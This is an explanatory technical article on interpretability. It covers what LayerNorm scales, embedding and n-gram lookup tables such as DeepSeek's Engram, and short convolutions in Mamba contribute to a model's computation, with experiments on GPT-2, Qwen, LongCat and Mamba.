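The strongest evidence that all this matters little comes from models that no longer have a normalization scale. Heimersheim first removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small, fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens, and concluded that the layers are not crucial after training. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

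They replaced σ(x) with a constant, the average standard deviation over a batch of text, and kept the mean subtraction, gains and biases. This leaves a fixed linear map plus a bias, which can be folded completely into the weights that follow. Replacing σ(x) everywhere at once damaged the model irreparably, so they removed the normalization layers one at a time and fine-tuned in between. In GPT-2 Small, they removed the normalization in front of the first MLP at training step 20 and another every two steps. After the MLPs, they did the same for the part of each attention layer that compares positions, then for the part that copies information, and removed the final normalization at step 104. Fine-tuning continued to step 300, at about half a million tokens per step.

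The team also added a penalty for differences in σ between positions, measured at the final normalization. This trained the model to produce vectors of similar length, so that a constant would fit them better. An earlier procedure without the penalty had worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models.

As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorm intact and without the penalty. The table gives the loss on a filtered version of The Pile, a large collection of text. The last column is the difference in loss between the two fine-tuned versions of each model.

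| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

A loss increase of 0.065 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 6% lower, and an increase of 0.017 means it is under 2% lower. These effects are small, but longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference, so the normalization scale seems to provide a small benefit that the rest of the model cannot fully replace.

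On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused this difference. They contained tabs and other characters missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached millions. The median loss was close to the original's. Normalization prevents such extremes in the original because a normalized vector has a fixed length before the gains apply, which caps every logit. With a constant divisor, an unusually long vector produces unusually large logits. Average loss on familiar text barely reflects this protection, because such vectors rarely occur there.

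### Which analyses improved

The models without LayerNorm let Baroni and colleagues check how far the frozen scale distorts direct logit attribution. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output $c$ from the final residual vector $z$ and let the model recompute the scale:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\mathrm{LN}(z)\,W_U-\mathrm{LN}(z-c)\,W_U.$$

They call this the direct effect, although Stolfo and colleagues use that term for the effect with the scale held constant. Direct logit attribution instead divides $c$ by the scale the model had already computed. If $u$ is the folded unembedding column for the correct token, the difference between the two is

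$$\mathrm{DE}(c)-\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma(z)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(z-c)}\Big)\,(z-c)\cdot u.$$

The first factor is usually small, but it multiplies the contribution of everything in the model except the head. If the head's own effect is modest, the product can be as large as that effect.

The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect in the original GPT-2 Small (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%) and 58% in the fine-tuned control. It was necessarily 0% in the model without LayerNorm, because both scales in the formula are then the same constant. The 49% is the informative figure because it measures the error of an approximation that researchers routinely use on the original model.

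The 49% figure seems to conflict with the result for random neurons in the same model, where freezing the scale made no significant difference. But the two studies measured different things. An attention head usually writes a larger vector than a single neuron, and removing a vector entirely disturbs the scale more than replacing it with its average. Baroni and colleagues also compared logits, whereas Stolfo and colleagues compared losses. A logit error can include a shift common to all tokens, which leaves every probability unchanged. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit to exclude such shifts, but the formulas for the 49% figure do not include that step, so the error in probabilities may be smaller.

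Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching from gradients so that researchers don't have to run the model again for every component. Interpretability researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the method's error. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 name-completion prompts like those of Wang and colleagues, patching the residual stream at each layer. Without LayerNorm, the error changed by an average of −0.026 on a scale where positive numbers mean improvement, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The errors must come mostly from other nonlinear parts, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs.

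### Confidence after removal

A reader commenting on Heimersheim's 2024 post about the first removal of LayerNorm predicted that entropy neurons would not survive it. Baroni and colleagues, who call them confidence neurons, found the same neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removal, still with large weights and still writing in directions that the unembedding ignores. But ablating the top three changed the loss in the original model and not in the one without LayerNorm, because the neurons could affect the output only through LayerNorm.

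The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its predictions and how often they are correct, rose to 0.034. The July 2025 version of the paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a typo for 0.019, since the confidence interval printed beside it is 0.018 to 0.020 and the paper reports 0.022 for the original GPT-2 XL. If so, the error nearly doubled rather than rising eighteenfold.

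The disabled neurons explain only part of the change. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by a little over 3%, whereas removing LayerNorm lowered it by 11.5%. Fine-tuning itself may explain some of the rest. In GPT-2 XL, the only size for which the paper also tabulates the control's entropy, entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the fine-tuned control. There, ordinary fine-tuning reduced entropy more than fine-tuning with LayerNorm removal did, although calibration got worse only in the model without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control brought its entropy level with that of the model without LayerNorm, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained. The team takes this as a sign that removing LayerNorm does more than disable these neurons.

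### Replaceable does not mean unused

These results show that a model can learn to work without the scale, but they don't show whether the original model used it. They therefore don't support the conclusion in the first version of the paper that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Testing whether the original model uses the scale requires changing the scale and leaving the rest of the model alone. Fine-tuning changes all the other weights too, and the penalty on differences in σ trains away the variation that the removal discards. Similarly, an image network trained without BatchNorm's gains can learn to make up for them elsewhere.

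The paper's results show that the original models used the scale, since removing every scale at once, without letting the models adapt, broke them. The scale may have been doing nothing more subtle than correcting for length, but the models still depended on that correction. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the vector at the first position of a text grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600 in an early layer. Dividing it by an average scale would leave it several times too long for the layers that take it as input, and such errors would build up from layer to layer.

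After removal, the length of the first position's vector stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the model, close to the lengths of the other vectors. The control kept the long vector, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the change. The change also occurred when the team trained without the penalty. The share of attention heads that directed at least 30% of their attention to the first position fell from 55% to 45%. The attention and MLP layers had evidently taken over keeping vectors at a suitable length. In the terms used for displaced computation, the removal was the constraint, but it moved computation onto the main path instead of away from it.

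Someone who studied only the model without LayerNorm would therefore draw some false conclusions about the original, such as that its entropy neurons do nothing. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using one model as a stand-in for the other. But the behavior that depends on the scale has a limited effect on the original's average performance. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the loss by only 0.1%. The scale matters much more when analyzing confidence or rare inputs than when analyzing which token the model ranks first.

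Baroni and colleagues later softened their claim. In the workshop version of September 2025, they wrote that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance. The ICLR 2026 version adds "Small" to the title, making it *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and its abstract limits the statement to "these models". That wording fits the evidence because it covers only what GPT-2 can do without after fine-tuning, not what the scale did before.

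### Newer and larger models

A different removal procedure gives similar results. In *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) blend ordinary normalization with a fixed rescaling and gradually shift the mixture until only the fixed rescaling remains. One setting controls every layer, so they remove all the scales together. Their success suggests that the earlier attempt to remove them all at once failed because it was sudden. On the four GPT-2 models, their losses were close to those of Baroni and colleagues. Their GPT-2 XL with all normalization removed had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, so removal does not inevitably produce an average loss of 130.

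They also trained small models from scratch, with 1 to 30 million parameters, on simple children's stories. These models used normalization early in training and ended without it, at a cost of 0.8 to 1.8% in loss. The final normalization proved harder to give up than the internal ones. While it is in place, lengthening the last residual vector has no effect on the logits, so the gradient never pushes in that direction:

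$$\nabla_h L\cdot h=0.$$

Without a final normalization, once the correct token is ahead, the model can keep lowering its loss by making the vector longer, which makes the logits grow. Kanavalau and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that keeps the vector near a fixed length. The equation may also help explain why entropy neurons exist. A model with a final normalization cannot lower its confidence by shrinking the whole vector, but it can by adding length in directions that the unembedding ignores.

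Some newer designs have no shared scale. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace normalization with tanh, an S-shaped function applied to each entry separately, and match or exceed the performance of normalized models. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) searches systematically for better functions. In such a model, the neuron in the four-entry example would have no effect, because the fourth entry could not change the first two. Direct logit attribution would still be an approximation, because tanh is also nonlinear.

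The scale may do more in looped transformers, which run the same block repeatedly on its own output. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) finds that LayerNorm makes the block less sensitive to small changes as its activations grow, which helps the loop settle. A frozen scale would miss this adjustment between passes.

The evidence that models use the normalization scale and the evidence that it can be replaced come from models of different sizes. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons acting through the scale in a 7-billion-parameter model that uses RMSNorm, while GPT-2 XL, the largest model in either set of removal experiments, has 1.5 billion parameters. Within the GPT-2 family, confidence neurons matter less as the models get bigger, according to the team's blog post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The team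 suggests that the ignored directions may be less distinct in larger models. They had also begun removing LayerNorm from Pythia but ran out of time. The ICLR 2026 slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, still list three open questions: whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, why models without LayerNorm are overconfident, and what causes the instability during removal.

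## What do embeddings and lookup tables do?

An embedding table only returns stored vectors, but training can store the results of arithmetic in them. This is possible because a table can hold any function of the key that selects a row. An ordinary embedding has one row per token, so it can hold any function of a single token. Some recent models also have much larger tables whose keys are short sequences of tokens, and these can hold functions of several neighboring tokens.

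### Sines and cosines in the embedding

The clearest example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, which Zhong and Andreas got randomly initialized transformers to do by training only the embeddings and unembedding. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had earlier trained a whole one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm. The embedding turned each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The attention and MLP layers combined these into the sine and cosine of the sum, and the unembedding converted the result into scores for the possible answers.

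A 12-hour clock with one frequency shows who does what. Each hour is 30 degrees, so the embedding stores the number 3 as the cosine and sine of 90°, which are (0, 1), and 4 as those of 120°, which are (−0.5, 0.866). To add them, the later layers need only the angle-addition formulas:

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b = 0\times(-0.5)-1\times 0.866=-0.866$$

$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b = 1\times(-0.5)+0\times 0.866=-0.5$$

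The point (−0.866, −0.5) lies at 210°, which is 7 o'clock. The unembedding scores each candidate $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and this point, so 7 scores 1, only slightly more than the 0.87 that 6 and 8 score. A second frequency that goes around the clock five times as fast adds 1 to the score for 7 and subtracts 0.87 from the scores for 6 and 8. The right answer then totals 2, and every other candidate totals at most 1. This wider margin is presumably why the trained network uses several frequencies.

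Sine and cosine are nonlinear functions, and no layer of the network computes them. A researcher who took the embedding's output as given could describe the multiplications correctly and still not know why they amount to addition. The embedding also passes the test for a side component that matters, because swapping its rows for 4 and 5 would make the network answer 8 to 3 + 4, with every attention and MLP weight unchanged. Nanda and colleagues avoided this gap by analyzing the embedding along with the rest of the network, so only studies that start after the embedding overlook its computation.

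This embedding cannot combine the two numbers, because each lookup depends on only one of them. A table with a row for every pair would need 144 rows to hold all the sums on the clock, and then no layer would have to add anything.

### Word frequency in the output bias

Constants at the other end of a model can also carry information. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the biases in the final prediction step of GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They found that these biases do much of the work of matching the models' predictions to how often each word occurs in text. In GPT-2, the bias is the β of the final LayerNorm. With $z$ for the last residual vector, the logits are

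$$\Big(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma\Big)W_U+\beta W_U .$$

The last term is a fixed number for each vocabulary entry, regardless of the input. Attention heads and MLP layers write only to $z$, so direct logit attribution doesn't attribute this term to any of them. If a model gives a higher logit to a common word than to a rare one, some of the difference may come from this term rather than from any layer.

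The fixed bias term can't respond to context, unlike the neurons Stolfo and colleagues found that shift predictions toward or away from token frequency. But Kobayashi and colleagues could make the model's text more varied by adjusting the bias during generation, in one setting without losing quality.

### From words to phrases

An ordinary embedding has no row for a name that spans several tokens, so the model's layers have to build a representation of what the name refers to. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work in which researchers decoded a model's vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The decoded text described Wales as a country in the first three layers, the title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6.

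The ordinary embeddings may already supply part of such a phrase vector. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of neighboring tokens in Qwen3-8B and compared the averages with the model's hidden states. At the two layers they later modified, the cosine similarity was 0.31 and 0.14, compared with 0.17 and 0.08 when the averages were shuffled to other positions. This is weak evidence that the averages capture phrases, because each one includes the current token's embedding, which is also the initial value of the residual stream. Still, adding the averages to the stream without any training raised the mean score on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six small models.

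Cheng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a model a trained lookup table of phrases. They designed this module, called Engram, so that the model's layers would not have to reconstruct fixed phrases themselves.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram's lookup first uses a fixed map to merge tokens that differ only in capitalization or similar ways, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space in front. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, Engram then takes the last two merged tokens (the 2-gram) and the last three (the 3-gram).

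Such a vocabulary allows nearly ten billion 2-grams and about a hundred thousand times as many 3-grams, too many for the table to have a row for each. Engram therefore uses a hash, a fixed formula that turns an n-gram into a row number. Different n-grams can get the same row number, so Engram applies eight hash functions to each n-gram, each with its own table. Two n-grams that collide in one table are unlikely to collide in all of them. The module joins the fetched rows into one vector, $e_t$.

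Up to this point the result depends only on the text of the n-gram. The next step takes account of context, using the model's current hidden state $h_t$ at that position. Two learned matrices turn the fetched vector into a key $k_t=W_Ke_t$ and a value $v_t=W_Ve_t$, and a gate between 0 and 1 decides how much of the value to let through:

$$\alpha_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k_t)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \tilde v_t=\alpha_t v_t .$$

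Ignoring the learned gains, both normalized vectors have length $\sqrt d$, so the number inside the sigmoid is $\sqrt d$ times the cosine of the angle between them. In the 27-billion-parameter version, $d$ is 2,560 and $\sqrt d$ is about 51. A cosine of 0.1 therefore sets the gate to 0.99, and a cosine of −0.1 sets it to 0.01. If the two vectors are unrelated, with a cosine of zero, the gate still lets half the value through. To suppress a misleading lookup, such as one caused by a hash collision, the model has to make the cosine between the hidden state and the key slightly negative.

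A short convolution, also used in state space models, then combines the current gated value with those from three, six and nine tokens back. Since each value covers up to three tokens, the output can draw on the last twelve tokens. Engram adds the result to the residual stream before the layer's attention and MLP steps. The convolution mattered little, but removing the gate or the merging of tokens raised the loss noticeably.

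### What the table did for the model

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. These models replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The unused experts are the sparse part of the parameter budget. The team moved some of this sparse budget from experts to Engram's table, while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed.

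At both sizes, the best split put 20 to 25% of the sparse budget in the table. In the larger model this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which makes the correct token about 1.4% more probable on average. Putting much more than that in the table made the model worse again, but even at 60% it still matched the model with no table.

The main comparison used two models of 26.7 billion parameters, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, and the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters read at layers 2 and 15. The model with the table did better on all the benchmarks reported. It gained 3.0 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions (the paper's abstract says 3.4), and 5.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. It gained less on questions that ask directly for facts, with 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA.

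The team argues that the table improves reasoning by making the network effectively deeper, because the early layers no longer have to assemble phrases. They compared the two models' hidden states using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without a table. The Engram model's intermediate states also came closer to its final prediction at an earlier layer. But the layer comparison used only the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead the Engram model is on other tokens, such as those in the middle of an argument.

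### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also set the table's output to zero in the finished model and changed nothing else. Performance on factual benchmarks fell to between 29% and 44% of its original level, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29%. Performance on reading comprehension, where the provided text contains the answer, stayed at 81% to 93% of its original level.

Cheng and colleagues warn that the model never ran without the table during training. Later layers learned to work with its output, so removing the table takes away stored information and also gives those layers unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they zeroed attention heads and got noisy results. Because of this mismatch, Cheng and colleagues interpret only the two extremes, facts and reading comprehension, and not tasks that mix several abilities. But the mismatch cannot easily explain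 the gap between those two, since a generally damaged model should also do badly at reading comprehension.

Adding the table improved reasoning more than factual recall, although zeroing it might suggest that the table stores facts and the layers do the reasoning. The two results are compatible because zeroing tests what a trained model uses the table for, while the benchmark gains reflect how training with a table changes the whole model. The model without a table answered nearly as many trivia questions, so it must have stored the facts in its ordinary layers. Training with a table mostly changed where the facts were stored. The improvement in reasoning would then have come from the layers that no longer had to store them, and zeroing the table after training would not reveal it.

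Evidence from another company makes the reasoning gains less certain. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, reports a similar experiment with total parameters held fixed. The loss was again lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in the table, falling from 1.202 to 1.197. But benchmark scores did not clearly improve. BIG-Bench Hard went from 65.7 to 65.5, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 74.8 to 73.7. When the team instead kept all the experts and added a table, GSM8K rose from 59.2 to 64.0 and BIG-Bench Hard from 53.4 to 57.6. Even larger tables lowered the loss further but did not further improve these scores.

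The Qwen team also moved the table to different depths. Reading it at layer 25 gave the same loss, 1.541, as reading it at layer 1 or 2, and an average benchmark score only half a point below the best. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the table helps by relieving the early layers, because those layers have already run by layer 25. However, Cheng and colleagues had found that the benefit shrank with depth in a smaller, 12-layer model. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical, so the effective-depth explanation remains a hypothesis.

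### Which released models have such tables

DeepSeek put Engram into a released model in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters of tables and 552 billion in the rest of its language network, so the tables make up about a quarter of the total. It reads them in two layers and looks up 4-grams as well as 2- and 3-grams. DeepSeek left out the short convolution because its benefit did not justify the added complexity. The Qwen team's model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 51 billion parameters of n-gram tables and reads them in a single layer. LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 31 billion.

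Google's Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 include models with a simpler kind of table, called per-layer embeddings. Like an ordinary embedding, these have a row for each single token, but layers deep in the network also use them. Each layer multiplies the vector it looks up by a gate, entry by entry.

Each token uses very little of these tables. DeepSeek's model fetches 48 rows of 256 numbers per token, or about 12,000 of the 196 billion numbers in its tables. Because which rows to fetch depends only on the text, a computer can work this out in advance and keep the tables in ordinary memory, away from the chips that run the layers. DeepSeek and the Qwen team both do this, and they report the size of the tables separately from the size of the main network.

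Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, studied how to compress the n-gram tables of the three Chinese models. As a control, they made every lookup return zero. The results table gives scores with and without the lookups. HumanEval tests programming, and SQuAD tests finding an answer in a passage.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
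|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
| TriviaQA | 87.9 → 75.0 | 82.3 → 73.4 | 68.5 → 31.2 |
| MMLU | 88.2 → 82.2 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 80.8 → 28.5 |
| GSM8K | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |
| SQuAD | 89.4 → 88.7 | 95.3 → 94.8 | 87.4 → 78.6 |

In the DeepSeek and Qwen models, factual recall drops most, as it did in the first Engram experiment. But DeepSeek's released model keeps 85% of its TriviaQA score, while the 27-billion-parameter Engram model kept 29%. The share of a model's facts held in this kind of module evidently varies widely. A larger network trained on more text may learn common facts in its layers as well as in the module. The PopQA results fit this guess, since DeepSeek's score fell from 33.5 to 13.3 on questions about the rarest fifth of entities, but only from 68.3 to 52.0 on the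 most popular fifth.

LongCat-Flash-Lite shows what the caveat about training means in practice. Without its table, it scores close to random guessing on MMLU and can hardly do school mathematics. It would be wrong to infer that the table contains the mathematics. LongCat adds the fetched vectors directly, with no gate, so its layers have had no practice at doing without them. The model isn't uniformly broken, either. It still extracts answers from passages in SQuAD, yet on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, its English score drops from 96.4 to 23.8, about what guessing would give. (Han and colleagues gave LongCat different prompt formats from the other two models, so small differences between the columns mean little.)

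Making the rows less precise does much less harm than removing them. When the team compressed the LongCat table from 16 bits per number to about two, the model's GSM8K score fell only from 90.8 to 89.0. Replacing the rows with their average, or with those of another phrase, would help show how much of the harm from removing them comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar input.

In the compression experiments on Gemma's per-layer embeddings, much of the damage came from very few rows. In the base version of the 4-billion-class Gemma 4 model, crude rounding shifted the output probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.162 for the worst-affected kind of text. Keeping the rows for one token, the marker that opens every text, at full precision cut this to 0.030. In the instruction-tuned version, protecting these rows made no difference. Han and colleagues had tried to use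 the statistics of that version's tables to predict how sensitive it would be to rounding. They predicted the rounding error well but its effect on the output badly.

### Rewriting facts in the table

Zeroing a table removes everything in it at once. A more precise test is to change a few rows and see whether a particular answer changes. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *EngramEdit* to replace facts in a model, such as a person's employer. Despite the method's name, they ran it on LongCat-Flash-Lite, not DeepSeek's Engram.

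For each fact, the method has the model write several phrasings of the same question. It finds a single vector that, when added to the table's output at the last token of the subject's name, makes the model give the new answer to all of them. It then has to produce that change by altering rows, many of which other phrasings and other facts also use. It solves for all the alterations together:

$$\min_U\;\|AU-B\|^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\|u_j\|^2$$

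Each row of $B$ is the change one phrasing needs, $A$ records which n-grams occur in which phrasing, and $u_j$ is the change made to the table row for n-gram $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common n-grams, because they appear more often in unrelated text. Suppose a phrasing needs a change $b$ and uses two table rows, one for a common 2-gram with penalty 1 and one for a rarer 3-gram with penalty 0.1. The solution changes the first row by $b/12$ and the second by $10b/12$. Together these add up to $11b/12$, and most of the change is in the row that other text is less likely to use.

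After 2,000 successive edits on the CounterFact benchmark, the model gave the new answer on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of new paraphrases. Its score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. Of the other methods, the one that did best on paraphrases edits the experts instead. It scored 67.1% on paraphrases and 63.5% on unrelated facts.

Cai and colleagues then restored the original rows for one fact at a time. The new answers almost disappeared, as they did when the team undid every edit. Undoing the same number of randomly chosen edits, matched for n-gram length, had no effect. This shows that the altered rows cause the new answers. Restoring the original rows also avoids most of the problems with zeroing, because the model only uses rows close to those it trained with.

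A successful edit does not show that the table held the old answer. The method searches for any vector that produces the new answer, and that vector might override a fact stored elsewhere. The rival method got the new answer on 99.1% of edited prompts by changing the experts. If a successful edit proved where a fact was stored, each fact would be stored in both the table and the experts.

The edits are also limited because an altered row has an effect only when its n-gram appears in the text. About 2% of the paraphrases contained none of the n-grams altered for their fact, and these accounted for half the failures on paraphrases. On questions that require combining several facts, the edited model did about as well as one edited by ordinary fine-tuning when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason step by step, it had nearly three times the accuracy of the best alternative. Cai and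 colleagues suggest that writing out the intermediate steps produces the names that trigger the altered rows. After 5,000 edits, the model kept 96% of its average score on six tasks, but its score dropped more on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### What interpretability methods see of the tables

The common methods can be extended to these tables, but a tool written for attention heads and MLP layers will miss them unless someone adds support for them. In a model with a single residual stream, each lookup adds a term to the sum that forms the final vector, and direct logit attribution works on these terms as on any others. If the tool leaves them out, the contributions don't add up to the logits, so the omission is easy to detect. A sparse autoencoder trained on the stream after a lookup would pick up what the table added but would not show that it came from a table.

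The gate also causes a problem similar to that of the normalization scale. Treating a lookup's contribution as a fixed vector requires freezing the gate at its value on that run. If an attention head affects the output only by opening or closing the gate, the frozen analysis would attribute no effect to it.

The gate values show when the model uses the table. Cheng and colleagues plotted them and found high values at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Their model has eight gates per token, because it splits its residual stream into four branches and reads the table in two layers. Not all of the gates had an interpretable pattern, so the team plotted those that best matched phrases. A gate value measures only how much of the fetched vector gets through. The table's rows have no labels, unlike the entries of a searchable external store, and because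 of hashing each row may serve many unrelated n-grams.

Activation patching needs the most care. In the earlier example, researchers run a model on "The capital of Germany is" with an activation stored from the same sentence about France. In an ordinary transformer, later layers get information about a token only through the residual stream, so replacing the whole stream at that position replaces all the information they get about it. In the Engram model, layer 15 does a second lookup using the original text. If the researchers patch the stream at layer 10, this lookup still fetches the rows for "Germany", and later layers receive information about both countries unless the gate suppresses the mismatched rows. Gemma's per-layer embeddings create the same problem throughout the network, because they also depend on the original token rather than the stream. A patch can therefore make a layer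 seem to carry little information about the country when the model has simply looked the word up again.

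## What do short convolutions and position signals carry?

Lookup tables encode which tokens a model is reading, but the model also needs information about their order. Transformers get this mainly from position encodings. Many newer models also have short convolutions, small filters that mix each token with the few before it. Both are easy to leave out of an explanation because they seem only to prepare the input for the layers that do the main computation.

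### Pairing a key with its value

Mamba is a state space model, a type of recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps its memory in a state of fixed size. Each layer passes its input through a short convolution before updating the state. In each channel (one entry of the layer's internal vector), the filter computes

$$\tilde u_t = w_0u_t+w_1u_{t-1}+w_2u_{t-2}+w_3u_{t-3}+\text{bias}.$$

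The short convolution's filter weights differ between channels but do not depend on the text. In the 879,000-parameter Mamba that *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies, the filter has only 1,920 parameters per layer.

Leaving out some details, the state is a matrix $H_t$ that the layer updates and reads as follows:

$$H_t=a_tH_{t-1}+x_tb_t^\top,\qquad y_t=H_tc_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the filter's output passed through a nonlinear function, and the layer computes the decay $a_t$, the address $b_t$ and the query $c_t$ from $x_t$. In effect, the layer stores $x_t$ under the address $b_t$ and retrieves what it has stored under addresses similar to $c_t$.

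Suppose the text is "A 2 A" and the model should continue with 2, the value that followed the key A. Without the filter, the first layer computes each address from the current token alone. The filter lets some channels keep the current token while others hold a copy of the previous one, so the layer can compute the address from the previous token and the query from the current one.

| Token | Address without filter | Address with filter |
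|---|---|---|
| A | A | none |
| 2 | 2 | A |
| A | A | 2 |

At the third token, the query is A. Without the filter, it matches the first and third rows, so the layer retrieves A. With the filter, it matches only the second row, so the layer retrieves 2.

### Associative recall

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on a larger version of this task. Each text listed 32 key–value pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and ended with one of the keys. At the largest width, a two-layer transformer gave the correct value a probability of 100%, a two-layer Mamba gave it 90.3%, and Hyena, another alternative to attention, gave it 29.9%.

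To find where the models paired keys with values, the team replaced the relevant key in the text, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original activation at one position in the second layer's input. In the transformer, restoring it at the value's position raised the probability of the correct answer from 4.8% to 100%, so the first layer had already attached the key to the value. In Mamba, the same step raised it only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Restoring the activation at the final token raised it to 90.3%, so Mamba's first layer had already retrieved the answer. An analyst with only these results would probably credit the recurrent state, since nothing else in the layer reaches far back in the text.

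Arora and colleagues then trained Mamba with narrower filters. It failed to learn the task without a filter or with one of width 1, and began to succeed at width 2, the narrowest that includes the previous token. They also restored activations at the filter's output. In nine of the ten trained Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's filter carried the key to the next key, two positions later, where the layer could combine it with the value in between. Only one carried the key to the value itself, as in the three-token example. A filter of width 2 cannot reach the next key, so the models with that width must have paired keys and values some other way.

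Mamba's short convolutions pair the associated items, but its recurrent state still has to store the pairs and retrieve the answer. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba finds these associations through short convolutions and not through the state space part, which is right only about the pairing. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that both the state and the embeddings must grow with the vocabulary for recall to work. The design of the rest of the layer matters too. In *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), Mamba-2 did much better than Mamba on a task with several queries, even when their states were the same size. Short convolutions also don't explain every difference between Mamba and transformers. In *Refit the Probe*, narrowing the convolution filter to width 1 did not account for their different results on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence has an odd number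 of ones.

Training Mamba without the filter tests whether another part of the model can replace it. Nothing replaced it in associative recall, but something did in a second task, where keys and values can be any distance apart. An everyday example is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is John. Mamba scored 93.4% on an artificial version of this task without the filter, a little less than with it. Without the filter, restoring the activation at the value's position recovered most of the performance, as in a transformer. The recurrent state must have taken over the pairing, since it is the only other part of Mamba that moves information between tokens. This meets the test for displaced computation, although the computation moved into the part that most analyses would study.

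### Names one position late

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a filter moving information in a model trained on ordinary text. They gave a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters a three-name version of the name-completion task. In one example, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, and the text breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model should answer "Lucas". It completed about 96% of these prompts correctly.

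They first looked for the layers that had to move information between tokens. They disrupted all of this movement, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was in every set of layers they found this way. Its state stored each name one token after the name appeared, so either an earlier layer or layer 39's own filter had shifted the names. To find out which, they replaced the input to each filter weight separately with its value from a sentence with a different name. The result changed when they replaced the input to the weight that reads the previous token, at the position just after the name, so layer 39's filter had shifted the names.

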